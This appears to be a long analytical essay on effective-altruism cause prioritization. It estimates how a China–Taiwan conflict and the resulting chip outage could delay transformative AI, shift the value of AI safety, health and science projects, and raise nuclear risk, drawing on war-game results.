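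Confident predictions about Taiwan have a poor record. The Swedish Institute of International Affairs' *Is a conflict over Taiwan drawing near?* lists several. In 2022 the American admiral Mike Gilday said an invasion could come as early as that year or the next. The scholar Oriana Skylar Mastro saw a "100% chance of some sort of use of force" within five years, which leaves only 2027 for her prediction to come true. Failed predictions don't prove that the risk was low, since an event with a 5% chance of happening each year has about a three in four chance of not happening in five years.

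A yearly chance of 2 to 10% for an invasion or full blockade is therefore defensible. The officials' view supports the lower half of that range, and perhaps less than 2% in 2027. A quarantine is more likely than either, but less likely to stop the fabs.

### Tensions in late 2026

*Why PLA jet sorties near Taiwan dropped* (Zhang, 2026) counts 1,334 Chinese military flights near Taiwan in the first half of 2026, less than half as many as a year earlier. China also went six months without a large drill around the island for the first time since 2022.

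Chinese military activity rose again in the fall. *Strait Snapshot, November 2026 Update* (Connell, 2026) reports that Taiwan's defense ministry detected 294 flights in November, the most in any month of 2026 but 27% fewer than in November 2025. The ministry also detected more Chinese warships than in any earlier month of the year. Taiwan's defense minister said that a Chinese carrier group had practiced keeping other forces out of part of the western Pacific. *What China's Recent Military Surge Was—and Wasn't* (Yang, 2026) concludes that the activity was probably several overlapping operations, not one coordinated exercise.

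China seems to adjust these flights to suit politics. Only about four aircraft a day appeared in the week of the APEC summit, which China hosted in Shenzhen in November, and none appeared on the day Taiwan held local elections. Flight counts are therefore a poor measure of the danger of war. China's coast guard is more relevant to a quarantine. Its ships had made 72 incursions by the end of November, and that month they twice ran law-enforcement patrols in Taiwan's exclusive economic zone east of the island. China would need this kind of practice to inspect ships bound for Taiwan.

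Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May and in Washington in late September. *The Chain of Peace* (Pham and Scholten, 2026) calls the first summit inconclusive and says it produced no framework for tariffs or export controls. Since then Trump has delayed a package of arms for Taiwan worth about $14 billion, which he calls a "negotiating chip". After the September meeting he said only that Taiwan had come up and that Xi understood his position.

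Continuum Economics thinks the talks make China less likely to use force in 2026 and 2027, because Xi may hope to persuade Trump to weaken strategic ambiguity. If Xi succeeded, the risk could be higher afterwards, since China would have less reason to fear American intervention.

The risk of conflict may rise from 2028 because of Taiwan's politics. In the local elections on November 28, the ruling Democratic Progressive Party won 10 of the 22 top posts, up from five in 2022, though it could not unseat the Kuomintang mayors of Taipei and New Taipei. Ha (2026), in *China & Taiwan Update, December 1, 2026*, judges that this makes the party more likely to win the 2028 national election. But local elections are a weak guide to national ones, since the party did badly in 2022 and still won the presidency in 2024. American officials told Reuters that Beijing may consider using force more seriously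 if the party wins a fourth consecutive term, particularly with Lai as president.

### Do the chips protect Taiwan or make it a target?

Pham and Scholten argue that Taiwan's chips help to deter China because TSMC's fabs depend on foreign suppliers, so a conqueror couldn't easily keep using them as it could oil wells or farmland. If TSMC could make its chips with Taiwanese inputs alone, they argue, the fabs would give China a reason to invade. Some people think the chips keep the peace because a war would hurt China too. Bloomberg Economics estimates that a war with the United States would cut China's GDP by 11% in the first year. But Pham and Scholten don't attribute the deterrence to the amount of trade. Russia invaded Ukraine in spite of its trade with Europe and then found other buyers for much of its oil and gas.

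This argument explains why China would gain little from capturing the fabs, but it applies less to a government that only wants to keep the chips from its rival. Pham and Scholten also cite the political scientist Dale Copeland, who argues that trade prevents war only as long as leaders expect the trade to continue. American export controls have given China good reason to expect that trade in the most advanced AI chips will not continue.

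Powers-Riggs and Bresnick (2025) argue in *Taiwan’s Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target* that competition over AI could give China a reason to attack Taiwan. America's lead in AI depends largely on chips from Taiwan that China can't freely buy. If Chinese leaders came to believe that the United States was about to gain a decisive advantage, an attack could serve to both unify Taiwan with China and make the AI race more equal. They might also feel pressure to act soon, because cutting off Taiwan would do less damage to American AI once TSMC's plants abroad can supply the United States on their own. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick don't expect that before 2030.

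In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect states to threaten AI projects that could give a rival a monopoly on power, with anything from cyberattacks to strikes on data centers. As precedents, they note that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s, and that even the pacifist Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union.

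Those options weaken the case for attacking Taiwan. If an American company were months away from a decisive system, it could finish the work on its existing chips, and sabotaging its data centers would be quicker and much cheaper than a war. An attack on Taiwan would make more sense several years earlier, when Chinese leaders would have far less reason to be sure the United States would win the AI race. An attack would also slow China's own AI development.

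Chinese leaders may not think in these terms. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick say that Beijing may regard American excitement about human-level AI as overblown, and that it has concentrated on applying AI in areas such as robotics. This could change if American AI keeps advancing quickly.

Stratechery argues that the United States should sell Nvidia chips to China and let companies such as Huawei order from TSMC, but refuse to sell them chipmaking machines. China would then have more to lose from a war. It would also have more compute, so anyone who thinks a large American lead makes AI safer has a reason to oppose the policy.

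Beijing's claim to Taiwan is much older than TSMC, and chips are probably a minor part of its reasoning. CFR's *Will China’s Reliance on Taiwanese Chips Prevent a War?* argues that the chips give China more to lose from using force but don't change its wish to control the island. If Taiwan formally declared independence, China would almost certainly attack, whatever the economic damage. ICDS (2026), an Estonian think tank, reaches a similar view from history. Mao sent troops to Korea in 1950 and fought India in 1962 although China was badly prepared, because he saw an immediate threat. ICDS expects Xi to hold back in the coming years if Taiwan does not cross Beijing's red lines.

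Chips may have more influence on Washington. Goldstein (2026), in *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap*, worries that TSMC's huge investments in the United States will help draw the country into a war over Taiwan. He opposes fighting for the fabs, but if he is right, the chips also deter China to some extent, because Beijing has more reason to fear American intervention than anything else.

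For now, the political explanation fits the evidence best. Talks, elections and military readiness account for both the calm of early 2026 and the concern about 2028, and American AI was advancing rapidly the whole time. The risk described in the target argument could still grow. It matters here because it would tie the date of a conflict to AI progress.

### When might transformative AI arrive?

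As of late 2026, forecasts for AI that can do nearly all the work of human experts range from about 2030 to 2040 or later. If the yearly chance of its arrival is constant, a 50% chance by the end of 2030 works out to about 16% a year, and a 50% chance by the end of 2040 to about 5% a year.

Transformative AI could come later than these dates, because such systems also have to spread widely enough to change the economy. It could also come sooner if AI speeds up its own development. Any yearly chance from 5 to 25% is therefore reasonable.

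### How one AI forecast took account of war

Most AI forecasts assume that nothing will interrupt progress. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) included interruptions when they estimated the chance that AI would be able to do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less by 2043. They listed ten conditions, such as better algorithms, cheap robots and enough chip factories, and estimated the chance of each, assuming the earlier ones had been met. Multiplying the ten probabilities gave 0.4%.

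One of Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's conditions is that war does not delay AI past 2042. They began with other people's forecasts, which gave a 36 to 71% chance of a conflict between China and Taiwan over 15 years. They would otherwise have leaned toward about 30% for an attack on Taiwan and 10% for a global war, but they were asking about a world in which AI was well on its way to taking over most work. They expected this to frighten other governments, and a leader whose country faced losing its exports and military strength might lash out. They settled on a 40% chance of a severe war, mostly over Taiwan, and a 75% chance that such a war would delay AI beyond 2042. Multiplying these gives a 30% chance that war causes such a delay.

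One critic objected that this relied too heavily on TSMC, because Samsung seemed only about one generation behind and Intel about two, and Nvidia had recently used Samsung for some of its best graphics chips. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders answered that they expected a delay of a few years while Nvidia moved its chips to other fabs, not the end of AI. If transformative AI was otherwise likely to arrive in the five or ten years before 2043, such a delay might have an even chance of pushing it past 2043.

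An even chance is a reasonable answer, but it is lower than the paper's 75%. At 50%, war would be the obstacle in 20% of cases rather than 30%. The paper's figure may be higher partly because it also covers a global nuclear war, which could delay AI for much longer.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also thought in 2023 that Nvidia would probably lose a bidding war for chips to Apple. AI companies have far more money now, so they would get a larger share of whatever the surviving fabs could make.

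The 0.4% estimate looks far too low after three years of rapid progress in AI, but the war condition is only a small part of the reason. Removing it would raise the estimate only to about 0.6%. The estimate is low almost entirely because of the other conditions, including a 16% chance that running such AI would become cheap enough.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate a 40% chance of war over about 19 years, which is a little under 3% a year, or about 17% over seven years. They tell readers who expect transformative AI within five or ten years to substantially lower their estimate of the chance of an interruption.

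### Which comes first?

Let h be the yearly chance of a conflict and k the yearly chance of transformative AI. If both are constant and independent of each other, the probability that the conflict comes first is h/(h + k), because the chances of the two events in any short period are in the ratio h to k. Multiplying this by q, the chance that the conflict causes a long outage, gives the probability that matters for an AI delay.

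| Case | h | k | Even odds of transformative AI by | Conflict comes first | q | Conflict first and a long outage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle | 3% | 12% | 2032 | 20% | 0.5 | 10% |
| Fast AI, low tension | 1% | 25% | 2029 | 4% | 0.3 | About 1% |
| Slow AI, high tension | 5% | 6% | 2038 | 45% | 0.7 | About 32% |

These cases are only illustrations, but reasonable people could differ this much. The chance that conflict comes first depends only on the ratio of h to k, so doubling the chance of conflict has the same effect as halving the chance of transformative AI. In the middle case, either change raises the final result from 10% to about 17%. Someone who took the betting sites at face value and set h at 10% would get 23%.

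The choice of q depends on what counts as a conflict. It can be high if h covers only invasions, but should be low if h includes every quarantine. It is easy to mistakenly combine a broad definition of conflict with a q that fits an invasion, which can make the risk look several times larger than it is.

It is safer to estimate each type of conflict separately and add up the yearly chances of a long outage. Suppose that each year has a 10% chance of a quarantine, a 3% chance of a blockade and a 2% chance of an invasion, and that these cause a long outage in 5%, 40% and 90% of cases. The yearly chance of a long outage is then 0.5% + 1.2% + 1.8% = 3.5%. Quarantines are the most common conflict in this example but contribute the least. If k is 12%, a long outage comes before transformative AI with probability 3.5/15.5, or about 23%. Unlike the simpler formula, this method also allows for a mild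 conflict followed by a worse one.

Neither chance is really constant. If the risk of conflict is 1% in 2027 and 5% a year after that, and k, the yearly chance of transformative AI, is 25%, the probability that a conflict comes first is 14%, compared with 17% if the risk is 5% from the start. If k is 6%, the quiet first year lowers the probability only from 45% to 43%. A calm 2027 therefore matters more if AI is advancing fast.

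A constant k also implies that the average wait for transformative AI would be as long after five years of progress as it is today. If k instead rises over time, an early conflict is more likely than a late one to come before transformative AI.

### What if AI progress provokes the conflict?

Treating the chances of a conflict and of transformative AI as independent is a worse mistake if fear of American AI could lead China to attack. The years when transformative AI seems close would then also be the most dangerous for Taiwan.

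Suppose transformative AI is equally likely to come fast, with a yearly chance of arrival (k) of 25%, or slowly, with k at 6%. If the yearly chance of conflict is 3% either way, a conflict comes first in 11% of fast worlds and 33% of slow ones, an average of 22%. Now suppose fast progress frightens Beijing and triples the yearly chance of conflict to 9% in fast worlds. A conflict then comes first in 26% of fast worlds, and the average rises to 30%. This would most change the estimates of people who expect transformative AI soon, who often dismiss a war over Taiwan because there is so little time for one to happen.

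The value of q would probably rise too, because a government that attacked to slow American AI would make sure the fabs stopped, while one that wanted unification might try to spare them. But rapid AI progress could also make a war less likely if it gave the United States weapons that deterred China or led the two governments to an agreement on AI.

However, a conflict that begins because transformative AI is close can't delay it by much. In the basic case for a three-year outage, a system that was one year away would arrive about eight months late. So if AI progress provokes the conflict, an outage is more likely to come before transformative AI but will probably cause a shorter delay.

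## How a later arrival of AI changes the value of a cause

People who want to do as much good as they can with their money or careers often start by comparing causes, the broad problems they could work on. This is called cause prioritization, and it usually involves rating each cause on three criteria. Scale is the amount of good that solving the problem would do. Tractability is how much of the problem extra work could solve. Neglectedness is how little other people are doing about it, which matters because the first people to work on a problem usually find the easiest improvements. But neglect alone is a weak reason to give. Founders Pledge's *Philanthropy to the right of boom*, a study of nuclear philanthropy, recommends that donors look for undue neglect, since other donors may have good reasons to stay away.

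All three ratings depend on what the future is like, so a careful donor estimates a project's value in each possible future and weights it by that future's probability. If a long outage before transformative AI has probability p, and a project is worth w with that outage and v without it, the project's expected value is (1 − p)v + pw. The conflict affects the donor's choice only through p and the difference between w and v. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) applies the same method to AI safety. It separates the probability of each arrival date for AI from "leverage", the good a given effort would do if AI arrived then.

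### Separating danger from delay

A war over Taiwan could change the value of a cause through the conflict itself (the danger effect) and through AI's later arrival (the delay effect). Two hypothetical cases separate these effects. In the first, a war over Taiwan leaves AI on schedule. In the second, an earthquake wrecks the fabs and delays AI while the world stays at peace. Work on preventing nuclear war would become much more valuable in the first case but gain little in the second. A new malaria research institute might become more valuable in the second case, because its scientists would have more years before AI could do their job, but it might lose its funding in a war.

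Informal arguments often treat the two effects as one or leave one out. Joel McGuire's *An invasion of Taiwan is uncomfortably likely* estimates only the danger effect. It puts the added risk of a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 1.5 percentage points. Nuclear war accounts for 0.9 of these points. AI and biological weapons account for the other 0.6, because China and the United States would stop cooperating on them.

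The two parts don't seem comparable, because the 0.9 for nuclear war allows for the possibility that China never invades, while the 0.6 apparently assumes an invasion. McGuire gives a 50% chance that the United States would fight if China invaded and a 5% chance of nuclear war if the United States fought, so an invasion would bring a 2.5% chance of nuclear war. On a consistent basis, the added risk is about 3.1 percentage points if China invades, and about 1.1 points before anyone knows whether it will.

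Several readers objected that McGuire had ignored the effect on chip supply, perhaps the most important one. One suggested that a chip shortage might give safety researchers a couple of extra years but also leave China with a larger share of advanced chips once production recovered, which would tighten the race. The extra years are part of the delay effect, and the tighter race is part of the danger effect. The reader couldn't say which was larger, and a single verdict on "what an invasion does to AI risk" hides the fact that they push in opposite directions.

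### A worked example of the delay effect

Suppose a project takes L years to start working, then does the same amount of good every year until transformative AI arrives in year T and takes over the job. The project does good for T − L years, so delaying AI by D years increases the project's total good by a fraction D/(T − L).

Suppose AI would arrive in year 8 without an outage, and in year 10 after a three-year outage. That two-year delay is the top of the central range for an outage of that length. A slow project that starts to pay off in year 5 would then do good for five years before AI arrives instead of three, a gain of 67%. A fast project that pays off from year 1 would gain only 29%, because it would do good for nine years instead of seven.

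These gains occur only if there is a long outage before transformative AI, which has a 10% probability in the middle case. The expected gain is therefore about 7% for the slow project and 3% for the fast one. This hardly changes the choice between them. To match the fast project, the slow one has to do 2.25 times as much good per year with the 10% risk, compared with 2.33 times without any risk of an outage.

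| Case | AI arrives without an outage | Delay | Chance of the delay | Expected gain, fast project | Expected gain, slow project |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | Year 8 | 2 years | 10% | 3% | 7% |
| Shorter delay | Year 8 | 1 year | 10% | 1% | 3% |
| Very long outage | Year 8 | 4 years | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Slow AI, high tension | Year 12 | 2 years | 32% | 6% | 9% |
| Fast AI, low tension | Year 3 | 2 years | 1% | 1% | None, since AI comes too soon either way |

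The expected gain is larger if an outage is more likely, if the delay is longer, or if a project's benefits would otherwise begin just before AI arrives. For example, a two-year delay would triple the total benefit of a project that starts producing benefits in year 7, for an expected gain of 20%, but that total would be small with or without the delay. The table also shows why very large gains are hard to get. If AI is far off, a conflict has more time to happen first, but two extra years add proportionally less to a project that already had many years to produce benefits.

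The advantage of slow projects also depends on knowing roughly when AI would have arrived. Suppose instead that AI has a 12% chance of arriving each year, which gives an average wait of about eight years. A two-year delay then raises the expected benefit of both projects by the same 29%, because each year of benefit becomes 1/0.88² times as likely to happen. Someone this unsure of the date already counts the slow project's benefits in futures where AI comes late. The outage would therefore make all long-lasting work slightly more valuable without favoring the slowest projects.

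The conflict could also damage either project, so a cause can gain from the delay and still lose from the conflict as a whole. If war and recession cut the slow project's yearly benefit by 40%, that would cancel the gain from its two extra years. For the fast project, a 22% cut would cancel the gain.

*Neartermists should consider AGI timelines in their spending* presents a fuller model, in which a funder divides money between fast and slow projects over many years. In one example, the best fast projects do five times as much good in their first year as the best slow ones, but only a quarter as much in the long run. If human-level AI has a 50% chance of arriving by 2030 instead of by 2040, the best plan puts more money into fast projects. An outage, by delaying AI, would shift money back toward slow ones. According to the paper, the results are sensitive to the inputs, so the direction of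 the shift is more reliable than its size.

### Preventing the conflict, limiting its damage and acting afterwards

Preventing a conflict is valuable because of everything the conflict would destroy, and the work has to succeed before the conflict starts. McGuire suggests that Taiwan and the United States commit themselves more credibly to the status quo, and that Taiwan buy cheap but lethal weapons such as mines and drones. Doubling Taiwan's defense budget would cost about $17 billion a year. McGuire thinks this could let Taiwan field about 200,000 ground troops, enough to deny China the three-to-one advantage that attackers traditionally want. One reader replied that a visible build-up might lead Beijing to attack before it was complete. McGuire accepts that risk but thinks Taiwan still has time to build because China isn't ready to invade yet.

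Anyone who thinks that a delay would make AI safer has to subtract this benefit from the value of preventing an invasion. The subtraction is small on McGuire's numbers, which include a 7% chance of an AI catastrophe. A delay would have to remove almost half of that risk to offset the 3.1 percentage points that an invasion adds. If the chance were 50%, removing about 6% of the risk would be enough. Even then, war would be a terrible way to slow AI down. It would kill thousands of people or more, and nobody could control how long the delay lasted or who used the extra time. An agreement between governments could produce the same delay without the fighting.

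Damage limitation helps when prevention has failed, which is a reason to fund both. Founders Pledge calls this "robust diversification" and advises donors who can't tell which strategy will work to combine strategies that are unlikely to fail together, including some that still help in the worst futures. It found that at most a thirtieth of philanthropic money in the nuclear field went to work that takes effect after the first nuclear strike, such as keeping a small nuclear war from growing. Government spending on such work is hard to measure because much of it is secret.

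By the CSIS calculation, a total blockade would stop Taiwan's fabs in about two months. If that is all the warning there is, anything that takes longer to prepare must be in place beforehand. This includes physical stocks, trained specialists, agreements on who gets scarce supplies, and working relationships between Chinese and American experts. Neither government is likely to approve new relationships of this kind during a war.

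Money is more useful in reserve when the best way to spend it depends on the details of the crisis, and when organizations that can spend it well already exist. A quarantine that raises fuel prices and a war that destroys ports require different kinds of help. GiveWell (2026), which recommends health charities to donors, made about $50 million of grants in the first part of 2026 to fill gaps left by sudden cuts in foreign aid. It could move quickly because it already had researchers tracking where aid was being cut. A reader commenting on *Philanthropy to the right of boom* writes that donors who wait will know more about the war they face, but that some kinds of thinking can't be rushed by adding more people.

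Money reserved for a Taiwan crisis may lose much of its value in that crisis. Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) reports that much of the future money this large funder expects depends on "extremely volatile assets". Forethought notes that the AI safety community owes much of its wealth to investments in AI companies. Those shares would probably fall sharply if Taiwan's chips stopped coming. Donors who want money for the aftermath should keep it in assets that don't depend on AI.

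Waiting for the outage also makes no sense for a project that is worth starting now. In the basic case, a funder who starts the slow project only when an outage begins in year 2 gets three years of benefit instead of five. A reserve suits work that is worth doing only if AI arrives late.

### Would AI safety gain or lose?

The best argument that AI safety would gain from a delay is that researchers would have more time. The effective altruism movement, which funds a lot of AI safety work, has grown by 10 to 25% a year, according to Forethought. At that pace, a two-year delay would give it 21 to 56% more money and people by the time transformative AI arrives. Researchers would also know more and could use present-day AI systems to speed up their work.

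But a later arrival also leaves the world exposed for longer to dangers that an aligned AI (one that does what people intend) might remove. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, concludes that delay tends to lower total risk if AI is dangerous compared with everything else, and tends to raise it if not. One of the two sets of estimates in Forethought's note puts the chance of avoiding other catastrophes over the next century at 97% if AI research is fully automated by 2027, 96% if by 2035 and 95% if by 2045. Each year of delay therefore adds roughly a tenth of a percentage point of risk. In peacetime, a two-year delay would only have to cut AI risk by more than about 0.2 percentage points to be worthwhile, which seems likely to anyone who thinks AI is seriously dangerous.

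An outage, however, is a worse kind of delay than the one Forethought considers. Forethought expects AI to be safer in 2035 than in 2027 partly because a late arrival would suggest that AI is hard to improve. Progress from human level to far beyond it would then also be slower, giving institutions more time to react. A delay caused by a chip shortage would not be evidence that AI is hard to improve. McAleese lists both war and a "hardware overhang", a stock of unused computing power that suddenly becomes useful, among the things that could raise AI risk. An outage could end in a similar jump, because labs would have better algorithms ready to run when new chips arrived.

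Extra time also helps only if it goes to safety. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) sorts scenarios by how much political support safety has. With strong international cooperation, developers might get ten years for careful work. With support from the US government alone, they might get one to three years, and a leading company acting alone might have two to nine months. If a war lowered the chance of strong cooperation from 20% to 10%, it would reduce the time for safety work by an average of one year (10% of ten years). That would cancel half of a two-year delay, even if researchers used the whole delay well.

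War would probably reduce cooperation and openness in other ways. Governments might take over AI projects and classify them, and Forethought expects outside safety researchers to have less influence on a government project than they now have on AI companies. Safety researchers would also have to compete with armies for a nearly fixed stock of chips. To estimate the loss from broken cooperation, McGuire starts with a 10% chance of a catastrophe from AI or biological weapons. McGuire assumes that 40% of this risk is avoidable, that 75% of the avoidable part needs international coordination, and that 65% of that needs China and the United States to work together. About two percentage points of risk therefore depend on the two countries' cooperation. If an invasion cut the prospects for cooperation by a third, the risk would rise by about 0.64 percentage points.

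Each of those percentages is a guess, and even the direction of the effect is disputable. One reader of McGuire's essay thought an invasion might make a deal on AI more likely. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026) summarizes an interview with Ord, a philosopher who studies catastrophic risks. He thinks that even as rivals, China and the United States could agree not to build superintelligence once existing systems make the danger obvious to their leaders. He recalls that during the Cold War, the superpowers sawed bombers in half on the runway so that the other side's spy planes could see it. But they did this after decades of uneasy peace, and a government that had just lost ships and cities would have much less patience for checking its enemy's data centers.

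It is therefore doubtful that a conflict would make AI safer overall, but it could raise or lower the value of safety work. If a war makes AI more dangerous, the problem grows and so may the value of working on it, but secrecy and mistrust make the problem harder to make progress on. The work most likely to gain value is work that needs neither access to secret projects nor good relations with Beijing, such as training researchers and developing tests that an army could use on its own systems. Work on joint rules with China is worth more before a conflict than after one.

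### Science, institutions and global health

Many valuable projects take years to pay off. Ord's examples in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* include founding a research field, building an organization, finishing a PhD and rising to a senior post in government. He estimates that a book needs about five years to have much influence and that there is a one in five chance of transformative AI within that time, so a book would keep about 80% of the value it would otherwise have had. In the later interview, Ord allows for a loss of 20 to 50% on a five-year project, but says a project with 10 or 100 times the impact of the alternatives would easily make up for that loss.

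The possibility of an outage changes these numbers only modestly. If AI has a 12% chance of arriving each year, there is a 53% chance that it will not have arrived after five years. A two-year delay would raise this to 68%, but a 10% chance of such a delay raises it only to about 54%. The case for a long project therefore depends mainly on its large payoff, and the chance of a conflict adds only a little to it.

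The case for supporting scientific capacity is somewhat stronger than for the average slow project. If AI arrives late, human scientists will have to do more of the research that people now expect AI to do, in medicine and energy as well as in AI itself. Universities can't produce experienced researchers quickly, so a country that stopped training them because it expected AI to take over would have too few after a chip outage. Uncertainty about when AI will arrive is already a good reason to keep training them, and the possibility of a conflict strengthens that reason.

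A war over Taiwan could give institutions more time to prepare for AI but also make them less useful. Ord lists a Chinese invasion of Taiwan among the changes that could come by 2035, and advises people who plan for a late arrival of AI to be wary of strategies that fit only today's world. For example, a dialogue between American and Chinese regulators might gain two years to work, but the war might also stop the regulators from meeting. An agency that can inspect AI systems under either peacetime or emergency law would keep more of its value.

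Global health shows why donors have to judge projects and causes separately. A bed net lasts about three years, so if transformative AI is eight years away, the net does all its good before AI arrives, and a delay doesn't change its value. But with the delay, malaria would remain a problem for two more years, and someone would have to pay for more nets. Longer-lasting health projects and some animal welfare campaigns fit the worked example better. According to *What Animal Interventions are Fast Enough for Short AI Timelines?*, even a big success such as a company's promise to treat animals better can take years to help a particular animal.

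Coefficient Giving lets the arrival of AI influence its health spending. In July 2026 it raised its commitment to GiveWell's recommendations for the year from $175 million to $1 billion. Safe transformative AI could make the world rich enough to need less aid, so a funder who expects it soon has a reason to spend sooner. An outage that delayed AI would weaken this reason. But Coefficient Giving describes AI as a secondary factor. Its main reason to spend sooner is that it expects more health funding in future, including from other donors. If a war wiped out much of that future funding, Coefficient Giving would have a stronger reason to save than the delay alone would give it.

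### Is the probability too small to matter?

This objection is mostly right if we consider only the delay effect. A gain of 3 or 7% changes a decision only when two options are nearly equal, and Ord points out that a person's best option is often several times as good as the second best. A possible outage should therefore rarely decide someone's choice of career. The figure is more useful to a foundation with hundreds of projects, because some of them will always be close to the funding cutoff.

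The objection is weaker against the danger effect, because the possible loss is enormous even if its probability is small. It also doesn't rule out cheap preparation. Suppose a foundation would spend $100 million after an outage, and $1 million of planning now would make that money do 20% more good. At a 10% chance of an outage, the planning is worth $2 million. The foundation can get this benefit without moving its whole budget to a cause that will probably never need it.

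### Would AI make other work obsolete?

The worked example assumes that a project stops being useful the day transformative AI arrives. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes a similar view, as an objection to its own case for preparing early. On this view, the only problem people need to work on now is aligning AI, because an aligned superintelligence could solve the others.

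Rethink Priorities, a research organization, disputes this in *Do short AI timelines make other cause areas useless?*. After a solution is invented, somebody must still build it, pay for it and persuade people to accept it. Excellent HIV treatments exist, yet political decisions in the United States have cut the money and services that deliver them, which is estimated to cause 14 million deaths between 2025 and 2030. A cause's opponents will also have AI, which could make factory farms more profitable as well as help to develop substitutes for meat. Rethink Priorities grants that research on a poor country's health system is probably useless if AI changes everything next year, but could be extremely valuable if the change takes 20 years.

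These are good reasons to keep funding other causes, but they make the delay effect smaller, because postponing AI adds little to a project that stays useful after AI arrives. Suppose the slow project keeps half its yearly benefit after AI arrives and runs until year 20. It then does the equivalent of nine full years of good without the outage and ten with it, a gain of 11%. At a 10% chance of an outage, the expected gain is about 1% instead of 7%. If AI would multiply the project's benefits, as it might for a movement that influenced how people used AI, a delay would reduce the total good the project does.

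One reader of the Rethink Priorities essay raised a different objection, that even if AI leaves other work as useful as before, work on AI may matter more because so much depends on how AI turns out. A delay of a year or two hardly affects that argument, because it gives people longer to prepare for transformative AI but doesn't lower the stakes.

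## Nuclear risk reduction

A conflict over Taiwan would raise the risk of nuclear war whether or not it delayed AI. In the 1950s, when Mao was testing America's commitment to Taiwan, the United States drew up plans to strike China with nuclear weapons, as Sacks and Stares recall in *The Next Taiwan Crisis*. China had no nuclear weapons until 1964 but now has about 600, so any war over Taiwan that the United States joined would be between two nuclear powers.

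### How a war could turn nuclear

A government that is losing a war may use nuclear weapons because it fears defeat more than retaliation. Strategists call this "gambling for resurrection". If China's invasion force were stranded on Taiwan without supplies, the Communist Party might fear losing power at home and hope that a nuclear strike would frighten the United States into a settlement. An American president could also be tempted to use nuclear weapons. The United States has never promised not to use them first, and some American strategists have suggested using them against a Chinese invasion fleet.

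Conventional strikes on the Chinese mainland could also lead to nuclear use. China's conventional and nuclear missiles are hard to tell apart, and they may share command systems. American forces hunting for conventional missiles could destroy nuclear ones by mistake, and Chinese commanders might then want to fire the rest before losing them.

A false alarm could have the same result. China has been building radars and satellites that detect incoming missiles, and the US Department of Defense thinks it is preparing to launch some of its own missiles before an attack lands. Chinese leaders would then have only minutes to decide whether a warning was real. American officials have told China that an attack on US warning satellites would cross a red line. Chinese strategists answer that these satellites also help direct conventional attacks, so the satellites are fair targets.

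Beijing might also make nuclear threats early in a war to keep the United States out. Such threats are dangerous even if Beijing doesn't mean them, because the other side may respond by readying its own weapons.

*Confronting Armageddon* (Mark Cancian, 2024) reviews these routes and tests several of them in war games that CSIS ran with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The study covers only an invasion and judges nuclear use less likely in a blockade, although the CSIS blockade games showed that a blockade can grow into a general war.

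### China's arsenal and its no-first-use policy

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) puts China's arsenal at about 620 nuclear warheads. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, estimate about 600, with more in production. The US Department of Defense expects China to have more than 1,000 by 2030. A force of 1,000 would still be about a quarter the size of the American or the Russian stockpile.

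Drawing on Chinese sources, Hui Zhang argues in *China's Nuclear Buildup* (2026) that Chinese leaders have sized their nuclear force since the 1960s according to which country they considered their main adversary. The build-up may therefore reflect a new adversary rather than a new strategy. Many people in Washington instead see it as a race to match the United States.

Since its first nuclear test in 1964, China has promised never to use nuclear weapons first, and for decades it built its forces to match. It keeps most warheads in storage, away from the missiles. By one estimate, only a sixth of its warheads are with the units that would fire them. Preparing all of a larger arsenal would probably take about a month, and other countries would see it happening. But SIPRI thinks China may now occasionally mount a few warheads on missiles in peacetime.

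The main doubt about China's no-first-use policy is whether it would survive a war that China was losing. In 2005 a Chinese general, Zhu Chenghu, warned that China would use nuclear weapons if the United States attacked the mainland during a conflict over Taiwan. Chinese officials quickly disavowed the remark. The Pentagon thinks Beijing would probably consider nuclear use if defeat gravely threatened the Communist Party's survival. But most of the China specialists who played in the CSIS and MIT war games thought Chinese leaders would find it abhorrent to use nuclear weapons on the people of Taiwan, whom they regard as compatriots. The policy is probably a real restraint, but it would be weakest if China were losing, when it would be needed most.

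### Fifteen games of an invasion

The CSIS and MIT games adapt the earlier CSIS invasion game and move the invasion to 2028. The 85 players acted as military commanders on teams for China, the United States and Japan. Across the 15 games, the organizers varied how freely American forces could bomb the mainland with conventional weapons and whether China had low-yield nuclear weapons.

The commanders couldn't order a nuclear strike themselves. They had to ask their government, which the organizers played. The organizers approved every request because they wanted to see what would follow, but they didn't tell the players this.

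Teams launched nuclear strikes in eight games. China teams struck first in seven and an American team in one. In two other games, China set off only a high-altitude burst, which disrupts electronics without destroying anything on the ground.

| Nuclear use | Games | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None, or only a high-altitude burst | 7 | China withdrew in five, kept an enclave on Taiwan in one, and reached no settlement in one |
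| China struck first, and the United States hit cities or military sites in them | 3 | All-out nuclear exchange |
| China struck first, and the United States accepted its terms | 2 | Chinese enclave |
| China struck first, and the United States attacked its nuclear forces | 1 | Chinese enclave |
| China struck first, and the United States hit Chinese troops on Taiwan | 1 | Return to the prewar situation |
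| The United States struck first, at China's nuclear forces | 1 | Chinese enclave |

Impending defeat was the main cause of nuclear use. In 12 games the invasion began to fail, usually between the third and fifth weeks, because China had lost too many ships to supply its troops. Seven of those 12 China teams then used nuclear weapons. Most aimed at Taiwanese ground forces because they expected a strike on American or Japanese territory to provoke nuclear retaliation. Even so, the organizers estimated that these strikes killed between 80,000 and 350,000 civilians in Taiwan.

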